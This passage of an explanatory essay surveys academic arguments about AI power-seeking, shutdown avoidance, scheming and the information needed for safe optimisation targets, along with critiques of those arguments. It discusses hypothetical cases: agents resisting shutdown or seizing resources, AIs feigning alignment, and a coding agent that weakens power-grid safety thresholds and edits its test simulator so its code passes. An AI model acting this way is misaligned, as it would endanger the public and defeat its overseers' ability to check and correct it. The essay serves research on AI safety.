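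Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this. A world with many competing AIs has no dictator, but if one AI maximises staples and another thumbtacks, that world may still have no place for people. He thinks those who care about human values need enough power to protect what they care about, though not control over everything, and AI could upset the balance that has given them that power so far.

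## Why the best states for most goals may leave people without control

If a strong optimiser pursues the wrong target, the resulting world could be merely odd. Suppose an AI system's only goal is for a particular rock in the Sahara to be blue. It paints the rock, and people carry on as before. To expect a catastrophe, we need a reason to think that the states that score highest on the target also take away something people need.

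The usual reason is that a few things help with almost any goal. An agent that keeps running, has plenty of money and computers, and faces no interference can prove more theorems, make more paperclips or guard a rock for longer. Writers on AI safety call this *instrumental convergence*. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet, with everyone on it, into computers. In a survey of the arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two routes to conflict, in which AI systems might disempower people to stop them interfering or might seize resources that people rely on.

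An early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares covers the second route. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains the model. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent adds up how much it values the state of each. The agent doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to do so if it can use them to gain more value elsewhere. As in the earlier budget model, the harm depends on what the agent doesn't care about. Turner and his co-authors tried to prove a result that depends less on the particular goal.

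### One ending on the left, three on the right

A robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, staff switch it off for good. If it turns right, it keeps running and can settle permanently in the workshop, the greenhouse or the archive. Its goal depends only on where it ends up and ranks no two endings equally.

The robot has four possible endings. It is switched off if it turns left, and it can reach the workshop, the greenhouse or the archive if it turns right. Of the 24 ways to rank these endings, 6 put "off" first and 18 put one of the rooms first, so the best ending is on the right in three quarters of the rankings. Swapping endings gives the same ratio. In any ranking with "off" first, swapping "off" with each room in turn produces three rankings that favour the right turn, and no two swaps produce the same ranking.

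Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions, which they call an *orbit*. Suppose the options on one branch include a relabelled copy of the options on the other. Then, under some conditions on the environment, the larger branch is best for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as the smaller one, whatever the size of the rewards. For example, there are twelve ways to distribute rewards of 10, 5, 0 and 0 among the robot's four endings, and "off" gets the 10 in three of them.

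The result applies to shutdown because models of a task often represent shutdown as a state with no exit. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will usually prefer to end up somewhere else. By the same reasoning, it usually won't stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but it may pass through the centre on its way elsewhere. It can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. This depends on the agent being far-sighted. A robot that cares only about the next state compares "off" with the first stretch of corridor on the right, and is equally likely to prefer either.

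Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as roughly the average score an agent could achieve from there, over many possible reward functions. If every ending has a random reward between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 0.5 and the right branch has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers. Turning right is therefore power-seeking in this sense, whatever the robot's goal for the greenhouse is.

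The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Figures like these can arise when the route to more power is longer. Suppose a northern hall leads to three rooms, and an eastern hall is a shorter way to two of them. An agent that prefers short routes will use the northern hall only if the best room is the one the eastern hall doesn't reach.

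### Agents that don't maximise

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible plan. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the result doesn't require optimal plans. Their first example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and four of them give the highest value to a fruit rather than the ghost.

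This count also works for agents that don't maximise, as long as they are *retargetable*. An agent is retargetable if, whenever a setting makes it choose the ghost, a shuffled version of that setting makes it choose a fruit. If $n$ different shuffles do this and no two ever produce the same setting, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to a fruit as to the ghost. An agent that chooses the ghost under every setting isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it.

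The decision rule matters little in the example of the robot at the junction. A robot that seeks its *worst* ending also turns right for 18 of the 24 rankings, because "off" comes last in only 6. A robot that picks at random from its top two endings has "off" among them in 12 rankings and chooses it half the time, so it again ends up "off" in a quarter of cases on average. Any rule that uses only the scores and otherwise treats the endings alike will choose each ending equally often across the 24 rankings.

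Picking an ending at random is very different from acting at random. A robot that picks one of the four endings at random stays on three quarters of the time, which makes it hard to see what optimisation strength has to do with power-seeking. But a Pac-Man player who presses random buttons soon gets eaten. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

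We can extend the example with invented numbers. Suppose that without any optimisation, staff switch the robot off 97% of the time, and it wanders into each of the three rooms 1% of the time. The four endings score 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The table uses the Boltzmann optimiser and averages over all 24 orders.

| Optimisation strength $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the robot stays on | 3% | 9% | 32% | 65% | 75% |

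As with the railway switches, weak optimisation reveals little about strong optimisation. Only at high strength does the count of rankings take over.

Turner and Tadepalli find a similar pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. DQN, an early deep-learning system for such games, can't learn to leave the first room, whatever reward it is given. Go-Explore, a later system, explores far more of the game. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach all of them would leave under most rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, partly because people want methods that can train a system for many tasks.

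They speculate that the result would apply to a trained system's own goals if different rewards instilled correspondingly different goals. Reward changes a network during training, but the trained system may not pursue reward, or anything like it, in new situations. The tendency is harmless in some systems. For example, the owners of a robot that makes maps would want it to avoid being switched off by accident.

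### From having options to taking them

So far, the robot has been alone in the building. Turning right gives it more options, but doesn't necessarily leave other people with fewer, since the greenhouse may be open to everyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't prove this, and say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers others.

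Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture* is that goals that conflict with human interests tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because of the incentive to gain power. He based it on two claims. The first is that nothing counts as a catastrophe while people keep control over the future, because they can still make it a good one. The second is that realistic agents have no incentive to take that control except to use it for their own goals.

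The conjecture extends the theorems to situations that involve other people. An agent that seizes and fortifies a settlement gains options by taking them from the previous owners. Past some point, two agents that both want general control can't both have it, even if neither is hostile to the other. The conjecture also differs from value fragility in where it locates the danger. Human values may be easy to get slightly wrong, but people's ability to pursue them is fairly robust, since energy, time and skill can serve many versions of a good future. On this view, an asteroid strike is a typical catastrophe because it would ruin the plans of almost any agent.

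Turner allowed for exceptions. A system is harmless if its goal is best served by doing nothing, even though it conflicts with what people want from it. A system whose goal is to hurt people is catastrophic, but for a different reason.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that one agent's power comes at another's expense. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a counterexample in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Several friends order a pizza, and each will defer to whatever toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the conditions to future work. The blue rock could be a case where nobody objects, but a goal better served by every extra tonne of steel is more likely to cause conflict.

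Tarsney also shows that "more power" doesn't always have a clear meaning. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. One option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
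| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Suppose one option protects an agent from the worst outcome and another gives it a better chance of the best. An agent that is easy to please wants the first, while one that is hard to please wants the second. Neither option gives both agents more power than the other option does. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't predict which option it will choose, and most real decisions involve tradeoffs of this kind.

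Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a crowded world where none can hope for it. Even an agent with a good chance of such power might not seek it if doing so has serious downsides or if the agent already expects to get most of what it wants.

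### Would a misaligned agent disempower people?

Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems establish something weaker than the argument for catastrophe needs. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates the first gap with its author's own finances. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people who pursue money don't pursue world domination, and many would find it unappealing.

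The theorems on shutdown do not establish the third claim, because a robot can turn right to avoid being switched off without doing anything to the staff. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering humanity might not do this, for example because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. This example seems weaker against a very capable agent, which could presumably find substitutes for most of what people offer it. But the general objection is sound, and it matches what Turner and colleagues admit about resources.

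Thorstad also objects that, if the counting argument worked, the danger would be easy to fix. Engineers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With nine dreams at the junction, there would be nine endings on the left and three on the right, so the robot would turn left for three quarters of the rankings. If a clever robot would instead treat all nine dreams as much the same, the number of states on a branch is a poor guide to what it will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

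The second answer is more plausible. A robot that wants paperclips or theorems has little reason to care which sheep it is counting, but it would care a great deal about the differences between states of the outside world. That may well restore the conclusion that the robot would avoid Dreamland, but it relies on an assumption about which goals robots are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

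Thorstad also argues that misalignment alone does not show that a system is dangerous. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. For the argument to work, a system must either put far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Thorstad calls these *catastrophic underweighting* and *rapid swamping*, and sees no good argument that training will produce either.

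Whether the gains from taking over swamp the penalty for it depends partly on how much the system can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores one point for every million cups of green tea and loses 1,000 points for disempowering humanity. A weak system that could add 100 million cups by taking over would gain 100 points and lose 1,000, so it leaves people alone. A stronger system with the same goal that could add 5 billion cups would gain 5,000 points, so it takes over. Suppose instead that each extra cup is worth less than the last, with 100 points for each tenfold increase. Going from 1 billion cups to 6 billion then adds only 78 points, so even the stronger system leaves people alone. A misaligned goal can therefore be dangerous without rewarding disempowerment itself, but some misaligned goals stay safe even in a very capable system.

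Thorstad describes a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand morality better than the argument assumes. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the genie who can't tell what people meant, but not against Bostrom's genie, which may understand and go ahead anyway. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that those who predict disaster must argue for a severe failure of one or the other.

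### Counting goals

Counting goals doesn't show how likely each goal is. The robot turns right for 18 of the 24 rankings, but its probability of turning right is three quarters only if each ranking is equally likely. If training put "off" first in 99 robots out of 100, only one in 100 would turn right, even though 18 of the 24 rankings would still lead to a right turn.

Thorstad illustrates this with an example in which he values helping an old lady cross the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more bad arrangements, but doesn't make him more likely to have one of them. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard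 to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The best-known attack on such reasoning concerns *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it is free to act on its own. Carlsmith had described an argument that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers that training could produce. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions, and a function that gets the 992 examples right can give any answers to the rest. Nearly all such functions are useless on new questions, so counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail, but it actually learns to add.

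Training can also reach the useless networks. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. Many of these bad networks had internal settings close to those of good ones, yet ordinary training found the good ones. Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to assume every possibility is equally likely when we don't know how the process chooses among them.

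One reply from defenders of counting was that engineers avoid this failure today because they spent years developing methods to prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Another was that we should count settings of a network's internal weights instead of functions, since training searches over weights and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Counting settings would probably be a better guide, but nobody knows how to do this for goals. Turner sided with the critics and described his own two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments.

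A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. The robot example has the same problem, because the odds fall from three in four to one in two if we treat the three rooms as a single ending called "still on".

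A commenter objected that under almost any reasonable way of counting goals, those friendly to people would still be a tiny share. The author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but thought they should matter less the further the counting method is from how training works. The same seems true of the theorems. They show that an agent with an arbitrary goal and enough ability is likely to resist shutdown, so developers can't rely on luck, but they don't show how much real training differs from picking a goal at random.

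Bales and colleagues recommend studying the goals that future systems are likely to have, and give the same advice to critics, since Gallow's negative results also assume random desires. Belrose and Pope imagine one such case, a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the system searches through more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than to start blackmailing the management. Patients would suffer, but nobody would lose control of the hospital. This prediction relies on the classifier having learned only simple features of past cases. A system that accurately modelled what causes lawsuits, and could act outside the hospital, might give blackmail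 a good score.

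## How much information a safe target needs as the agent gets stronger

The hospital's lawsuit classifier would be a safer target if it contained more information about what patients and staff care about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to work out how much more information a target would need. They consider targets that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent is safe only if its target carries a great deal of information about true value, while a weaker agent can do some good with hardly any.

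### Ignorance and competence

In one of their examples, a coding agent works on the software of a power grid, and its target penalises outages. Some outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could forbid these tricks if they spotted them. Marklund and colleagues accept that no particular failure is inevitable, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

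An agent that knew nothing about power grids would probably do less damage to one than an agent that understood them. Most sequences of keystrokes have no effect on a grid, but most of what a skilled programmer could make a grid do would be bad for its customers.

Suppose a million of an agent's possible plans each lead to one of ten ordinary outcomes, and another thousand each lead to a different strange outcome, all of them bad. An agent that picks a plan blindly has a 99.9% chance of getting an ordinary outcome. An agent that knows where every plan leads, ranks the 1,010 outcomes arbitrarily and pursues the top one has a 99% chance of getting a strange outcome. This agent chooses among outcomes rather than plans, so the large number of plans leading to ordinary outcomes no longer makes those outcomes likely.

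Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two such reference points. The *contemporary value* is the average true value of the best behaviour that can be chosen without learning how this particular environment works or what people want from it. The *primordial value* is the average true value that a fully informed agent achieves when its target has nothing to do with what people want. If the contemporary value is higher, the designers can set a safety threshold between the two, and an agent whose average true value falls below that threshold counts as catastrophic.

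The threshold for catastrophe shouldn't be too close to the top of the performance scale. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The robot has done worse than no robot at all, but it hasn't caused a catastrophe.

### The lower bound

Marklund and colleagues treat true value as uncertain because the designers, who presumably know what they want, don't yet know which computer program would express their preferences. They could write that program given enough time, so the paper calls this *specification uncertainty*. The *mutual information* $I(f;g)$ between true value $f$ and a target $g$ is the average amount by which learning the target reduces that uncertainty. If the designers convey what they want in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least $I(f;g)$ bits.

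The main theorem puts true value on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1. It says that if the agent is safe, then

$$I(f;g)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{a}\left[\,s\log_2\frac{s}{u}+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-u}\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the safety threshold and $u$ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The extra term is necessary for the proof only because some outcomes may be worth less than zero. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $s$ and $u$.

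The remaining quantity, $a$, is the greatest *attainability* of any outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a fully informed agent would succeed if it tried to bring that outcome about, averaged over all the environments the designers consider possible. Very specific outcomes usually have low attainability, because they also depend on things the agent doesn't control.

Low attainability is expensive because the designers have to plan for contingencies. Someone who sends a friend out for dinner without knowing which restaurants are open has to name several. If each is open one night in ten, the list needs about ten names, and every name has to be a reasonable choice. The proof uses the same idea:

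1. Suppose no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. Averaged over environments, no outcome can then be the final result more than one time in a million.
2. The best case for the designers is therefore that the agent always ends up somewhere in the target's top million outcomes.
3. The agent is safe only if those million outcomes have an average true value of at least $s$.
4. Outcomes chosen without any information have an average true value of at most $u$. Raising the average to $s$ takes at least as many bits per outcome as the KL term.
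5. The true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others, and the costs add up.

(The proof first replaces the target with the best estimate of true value that anyone could make from it, which never makes the result worse.)

Suppose every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, one in a thousand is worth 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Identifying an outcome that is certainly good takes about 10 bits. The threshold requires only half the outcomes on the list to be good, so each needs only about 4 bits. At an attainability of one in a million, the target needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

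| Threshold $s$ | Average value without information $u$ | Greatest attainability $a$ | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 0.7 million bits (0.09 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | $10^{-30}$ | 1 in a million | 49 million bits (6 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits (500 gigabytes) |

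Attainability affects the bound far more than $u$ does, because $u$ appears only inside a logarithm. Critics of the power-seeking theorems doubt that nearly all arbitrary goals lead to disaster. If they are right and $u$ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the bound falls by a factor of about five but is still hundreds of thousands of bits.

Greater strength can raise or lower the amount of information the target needs. An agent that knows nothing reaches the contemporary value with no information about what people want, but an agent that knows what every plan will do needs a good target. More control over the world then reduces the number of alternatives the target has to cover, at least if the extra control doesn't also bring worse outcomes within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome at will would have an attainability of 1, and the formula's bound would be only about 4 bits, because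 the target would just have to pick out one good outcome. The requirement is highest for an agent that understands its options perfectly but can't control which options it has.

### Is half a megabyte a lot?

Half a megabyte, or about four million bits, is roughly the plain text of a novel. It is well within Yudkowsky's guess that the goals of a safe genie would take between a hundred and a billion bits. A modern neural network could store that much information many times over.

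Collecting the information might be harder. Developers often train a target on people's choices between two options, and each choice reveals at most one bit, so 4 million bits would take at least 4 million choices if there were no other source. Language models also learn a lot about human preferences from their training text, which is far longer than a novel. That helps only if training gets the information into the target, because the theorem doesn't count knowledge about people that the agent has no reason to act on.

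Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they expect much more extreme values. For the coding agent, an outcome is an entire future record of requests, data and logs, and they suggest specifying one might take terabytes. Any one record is very unlikely to be attainable, so they expect the target to need millions or billions of records.

The estimate of terabytes seems to be wrong, or at least much too high. By the paper's own reasoning, the KL term grows with the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one attainable record in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long the record is. It would take a terabyte only if about one attainable record in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ were safe.

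But their other factor alone makes the bound enormous. An agent's chance of producing one exact record, down to the last timestamp, is far below one in a billion. So "prohibitive" is fair if the theorem applies to exact records, and the dispute is about whether it does.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, even if two records of a day on a power grid differed by only one millisecond in one log entry, knowing that the first day was good would not help predict whether the second was. No real designer or learning system is this limited. The extremal Goodhart argument, in which the state that scores highest on the wrong target is about as good as one picked at random, depends on the same assumption.

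Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and partly solve it with a second theorem. In this theorem, outcomes fall into groups that are known in advance. All the outcomes in a group have the same true value, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form as before, but $a$ is now the greatest attainability of any *group*, meaning the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in it.

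This could make an enormous difference. Suppose each outcome has an attainability of one in a million, as in the first row of the table, and the environment is deterministic, so the agent either can or cannot reach each outcome.

| Outcomes per group | If the whole group is within reach or none of it is | If each outcome's attainability is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million bits | 4 million bits |
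| 1,000 | 4 million bits | 4,000 bits |
| 1 million | 4 million bits | 6 bits |

Marklund and colleagues use the assumption in the middle column to argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much. They reason that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and take the extreme case in which all outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. But similar outcomes can be equally attainable on average without being attainable in the same environments. If a storm rules out the record in which the lights stay on and the wind turbines run all day, a record in which a gas plant keeps the lights on may still be attainable.

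For a group like "nobody loses power on Tuesday", the right-hand column looks more accurate. The group contains a vast number of records, and a skilled operator could produce at least one of them on almost any Tuesday. But its outcomes don't all have the same true value. The group includes cases where the agent disconnected the safety equipment and got lucky, or where the whole region was evacuated. Excluding those cases splits the group into smaller ones, much as each patch to the Outcome Pump made the wish longer.

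The amount of information a safe target needs therefore depends on how many kinds of good outcome it must cover for at least one to be almost always within reach. If a few hundred are enough, the target might need only a few thousand bits. The second theorem doesn't establish how many are needed, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

### Other conditions

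The target in the theorem scores only outcomes. This restriction matters because inaction or simple behaviour is already safe in this model. If a target could score actions, it could specify "type nothing" in a few bits, which would keep the power grid at about its present level but make the agent useless. The bound therefore measures how much information safety needs for one kind of target. Rules about what the agent may do, rather than what it should bring about, might need less.

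The agent must also be a perfect maximiser that knows exactly what each plan would lead to. Marklund and colleagues say that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they note that developers usually stop training early and deploy a system whose internal settings no longer change, and that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an objective while it runs. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe.

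A further condition is that the outcomes the agent can attain are independent of what people value. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in their later paper, though they use it for a different purpose. People evolved to suit Earth, so they want oxygen, which it has in plenty. They have also spent a long time rearranging the world to suit themselves. If people's wants are linked in this way to what the world can provide, attainable outcomes may be better on average than arbitrary ones. A capable agent could also learn much about human preferences by looking at a city, but it would need a target that gave it a reason to use what it learned.

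### A revised definition of catastrophe

The later paper also replaces the lower reference point, which Marklund and colleagues now call "problematic". They had defined it by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, but whether that is terrible depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. For example, an agent that wants a rock in the Sahara to be blue may do very little harm.

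The new lower point is the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and follows the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. This definition doesn't involve an agent. The upper point is now the *baseline value*, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if it has fallen at least that fraction of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

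In the paper's toy example, the world is a position on a grid of 48 by 48 squares. Reward is highest near one square, lowest near another, and close to zero in most places. A person has already moved the world close to the best square and keeps nudging it closer. With the example's settings, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brings the total down to 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

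Marklund and colleagues use the building game Minecraft to argue that the full drop deserves to be called a catastrophe. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A very short program can destroy the city by filling every cell at random or leaving them all empty. But neither program would build the city the player hates most, in which every building is shaped like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far above the worst possible one, which only a malicious agent would aim for. Cross and colleagues define catastrophe by that worst value, but Marklund and colleagues don't, because they think that most people who worry about AI fear indifference rather than malice.

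The new definition, like the simplicity prior, depends on the choice of programming language. Marklund and colleagues dismiss as pathological any language in which the ideal city has the shortest program, but they leave open whether there is a deeper reason why very simple states are rarely desirable.

They also considered using an agent that acts at random as a reference point, but rejected it. Such an agent would hardly change anything in Minecraft, but random actions could do great harm in other environments. This limits the claim that ignorance is safe, since a blindfolded person who is harmless in a field may be dangerous at the controls of a chemical plant.

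The new definition affects the information bound less than one might expect, because the bound assumes that outcomes have independent values drawn from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a competent agent with an unrelated goal achieves the same average value as a random draw, which already settles the question that made the old definition problematic.

### Goldilocks' law

If nobody can supply a good enough target, the remaining option is a weaker agent. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' law*, applies the Boltzmann optimiser again, but to ways of behaving rather than states of the world. The baseline distribution is uniform over the best uninformed behaviours, and the optimiser rates each behaviour by its average score on the target. At a strength $k$ of 0, the agent achieves the contemporary value. They prove that if the designers can convey any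 number of bits above zero, some target within that limit and some strength above zero lead to a better average result than the contemporary value. The only other substantial condition is that some baseline behaviours sometimes turn out better than others.

The proof constructs a very poor target by multiplying true value by a small number $c$ and adding random noise, so the target can carry as little information as one likes. When $k$ first rises from zero, the average true value rises at a rate of $c$ times the average variance in true value among the baseline behaviours. This happens because the noise is unrelated to true value and cancels out on average, while the faint signal favours better behaviours.

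For example, suppose half of the power grid agent's ordinary plans are worth 0.6 and half 0.8, so the variance is 0.01. With $c = 0.1$, raising $k$ from 0 to 1 increases the average from 0.7 to about 0.701. The theorem doesn't guarantee more than this tiny gain, and the designers can't use it to work out when to stop raising $k$. At high strength the noise matters more than the signal, and the agent seeks the outcome whose score the noise has inflated most. If most distinct outcomes are strange and bad, as in the example with 1,010 of them, that outcome will probably be strange and bad too.

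The theorem only establishes that a suitable target exists. Another target with the same amount of information can do harm from the start, for instance if it equals true value multiplied by a small *negative* number, plus noise.

Developers already limit optimisation strength in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping its training early. Experiments with imperfect reward models have found that true value rises and then falls, as expected from the theorem. Quantilisers limit strength through the way the agent chooses its actions. A constraint that prevents catastrophe also limits how much good the system can do, which Marklund and colleagues regard as an open problem.

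### Asking along the way

Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent keep learning what people want while it operates. The designers can give feedback as they watch it work, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may pick up some preferences from its surroundings. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate this with a better genie for King Midas, which asks "are you really sure? even food?" before it does much damage.

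The designers needed 4 million bits for the contingency plan because they had to cover a million possible situations in advance. If the agent finds out which outcomes are attainable before asking the designers, they need information about only the present situation, and the minimum falls to about 4 bits.

Getting those few bits could still be tedious. If one attainable outcome in a thousand is good, and the agent suggests outcomes at random, the designers would have to review about 700 suggestions for an even chance of finding a good one. They must also be able to recognise a good outcome from its description. The power grid agent altered the simulator its engineers relied on, and an agent scored on people's approval might similarly alter the descriptions those people read. The Outcome Pump's regret button had a similar weakness.

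Information from people's choices can also be misleading, because people value some things only as steps towards others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous. In its example, which Van Roy also gives in his notes, an agent moves between three states: a common one worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth, say, 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and has to wait a long time for another chance.

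Suppose the wait averages 100 steps. An agent with the correct target keeps making the trip and earns about 0.2 per step. Suppose the designers instead give the stepping stone a small reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Under this target, the trip still earns about 0.2 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 1. The agent therefore stands there forever and achieves a true value of −1 per step, the worst possible result. This happens even though the target assigns the correct rewards to the other two states and rewards the goal twenty times as much as the stepping stone.

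Van Roy describes a similar result from an experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge. People compared short clips of play, and the researchers trained a reward function on those choices. To get a key, the player has to climb a ladder, so people presumably preferred clips that showed progress up it. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The researchers' model assumed that people judge a clip only by the rewards earned within it. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a model in which people also consider how promising the clip's final position is, so they may prefer a clip of climbing the ladder even if the ladder isn't valuable in itself. Van Roy adds that people may judge clips using distinctions missing from the agent's description of the world, in which case the learning system has to discover those distinctions as well as the rewards.

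## Language models optimised against an imperfect reward model

Researchers usually call a reward function trained on people's choices, like the one in the Montezuma's Revenge experiment, a *reward model*. Chatbot developers train one on people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is a proxy for what people want, and researchers can optimise it as strongly as they like and measure the result.

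### Picking the best of n responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes $n$ responses to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

To see how far this moves the distribution of responses, rank everything the chatbot might write by its score. A response that beats a fraction $u$ of the others is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning responses, which works out as

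$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| $n$ | KL divergence in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 | 14.4 |

Going from 10 responses to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much computing but moves the distribution only about four times as far. Best-of-$n$ can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before. If the chatbot would write a terrible response once in a billion tries, best-of-1,000 returns it in at most one in a million runs.

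Reinforcement learning (RL) has no such cap, because it trains the chatbot to write high-scoring responses directly. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original chatbot. The ideal result of this training is again the Boltzmann optimiser, with the original chatbot as the baseline and a strength $k$ that rises as the penalty shrinks.

### A gold model in place of people

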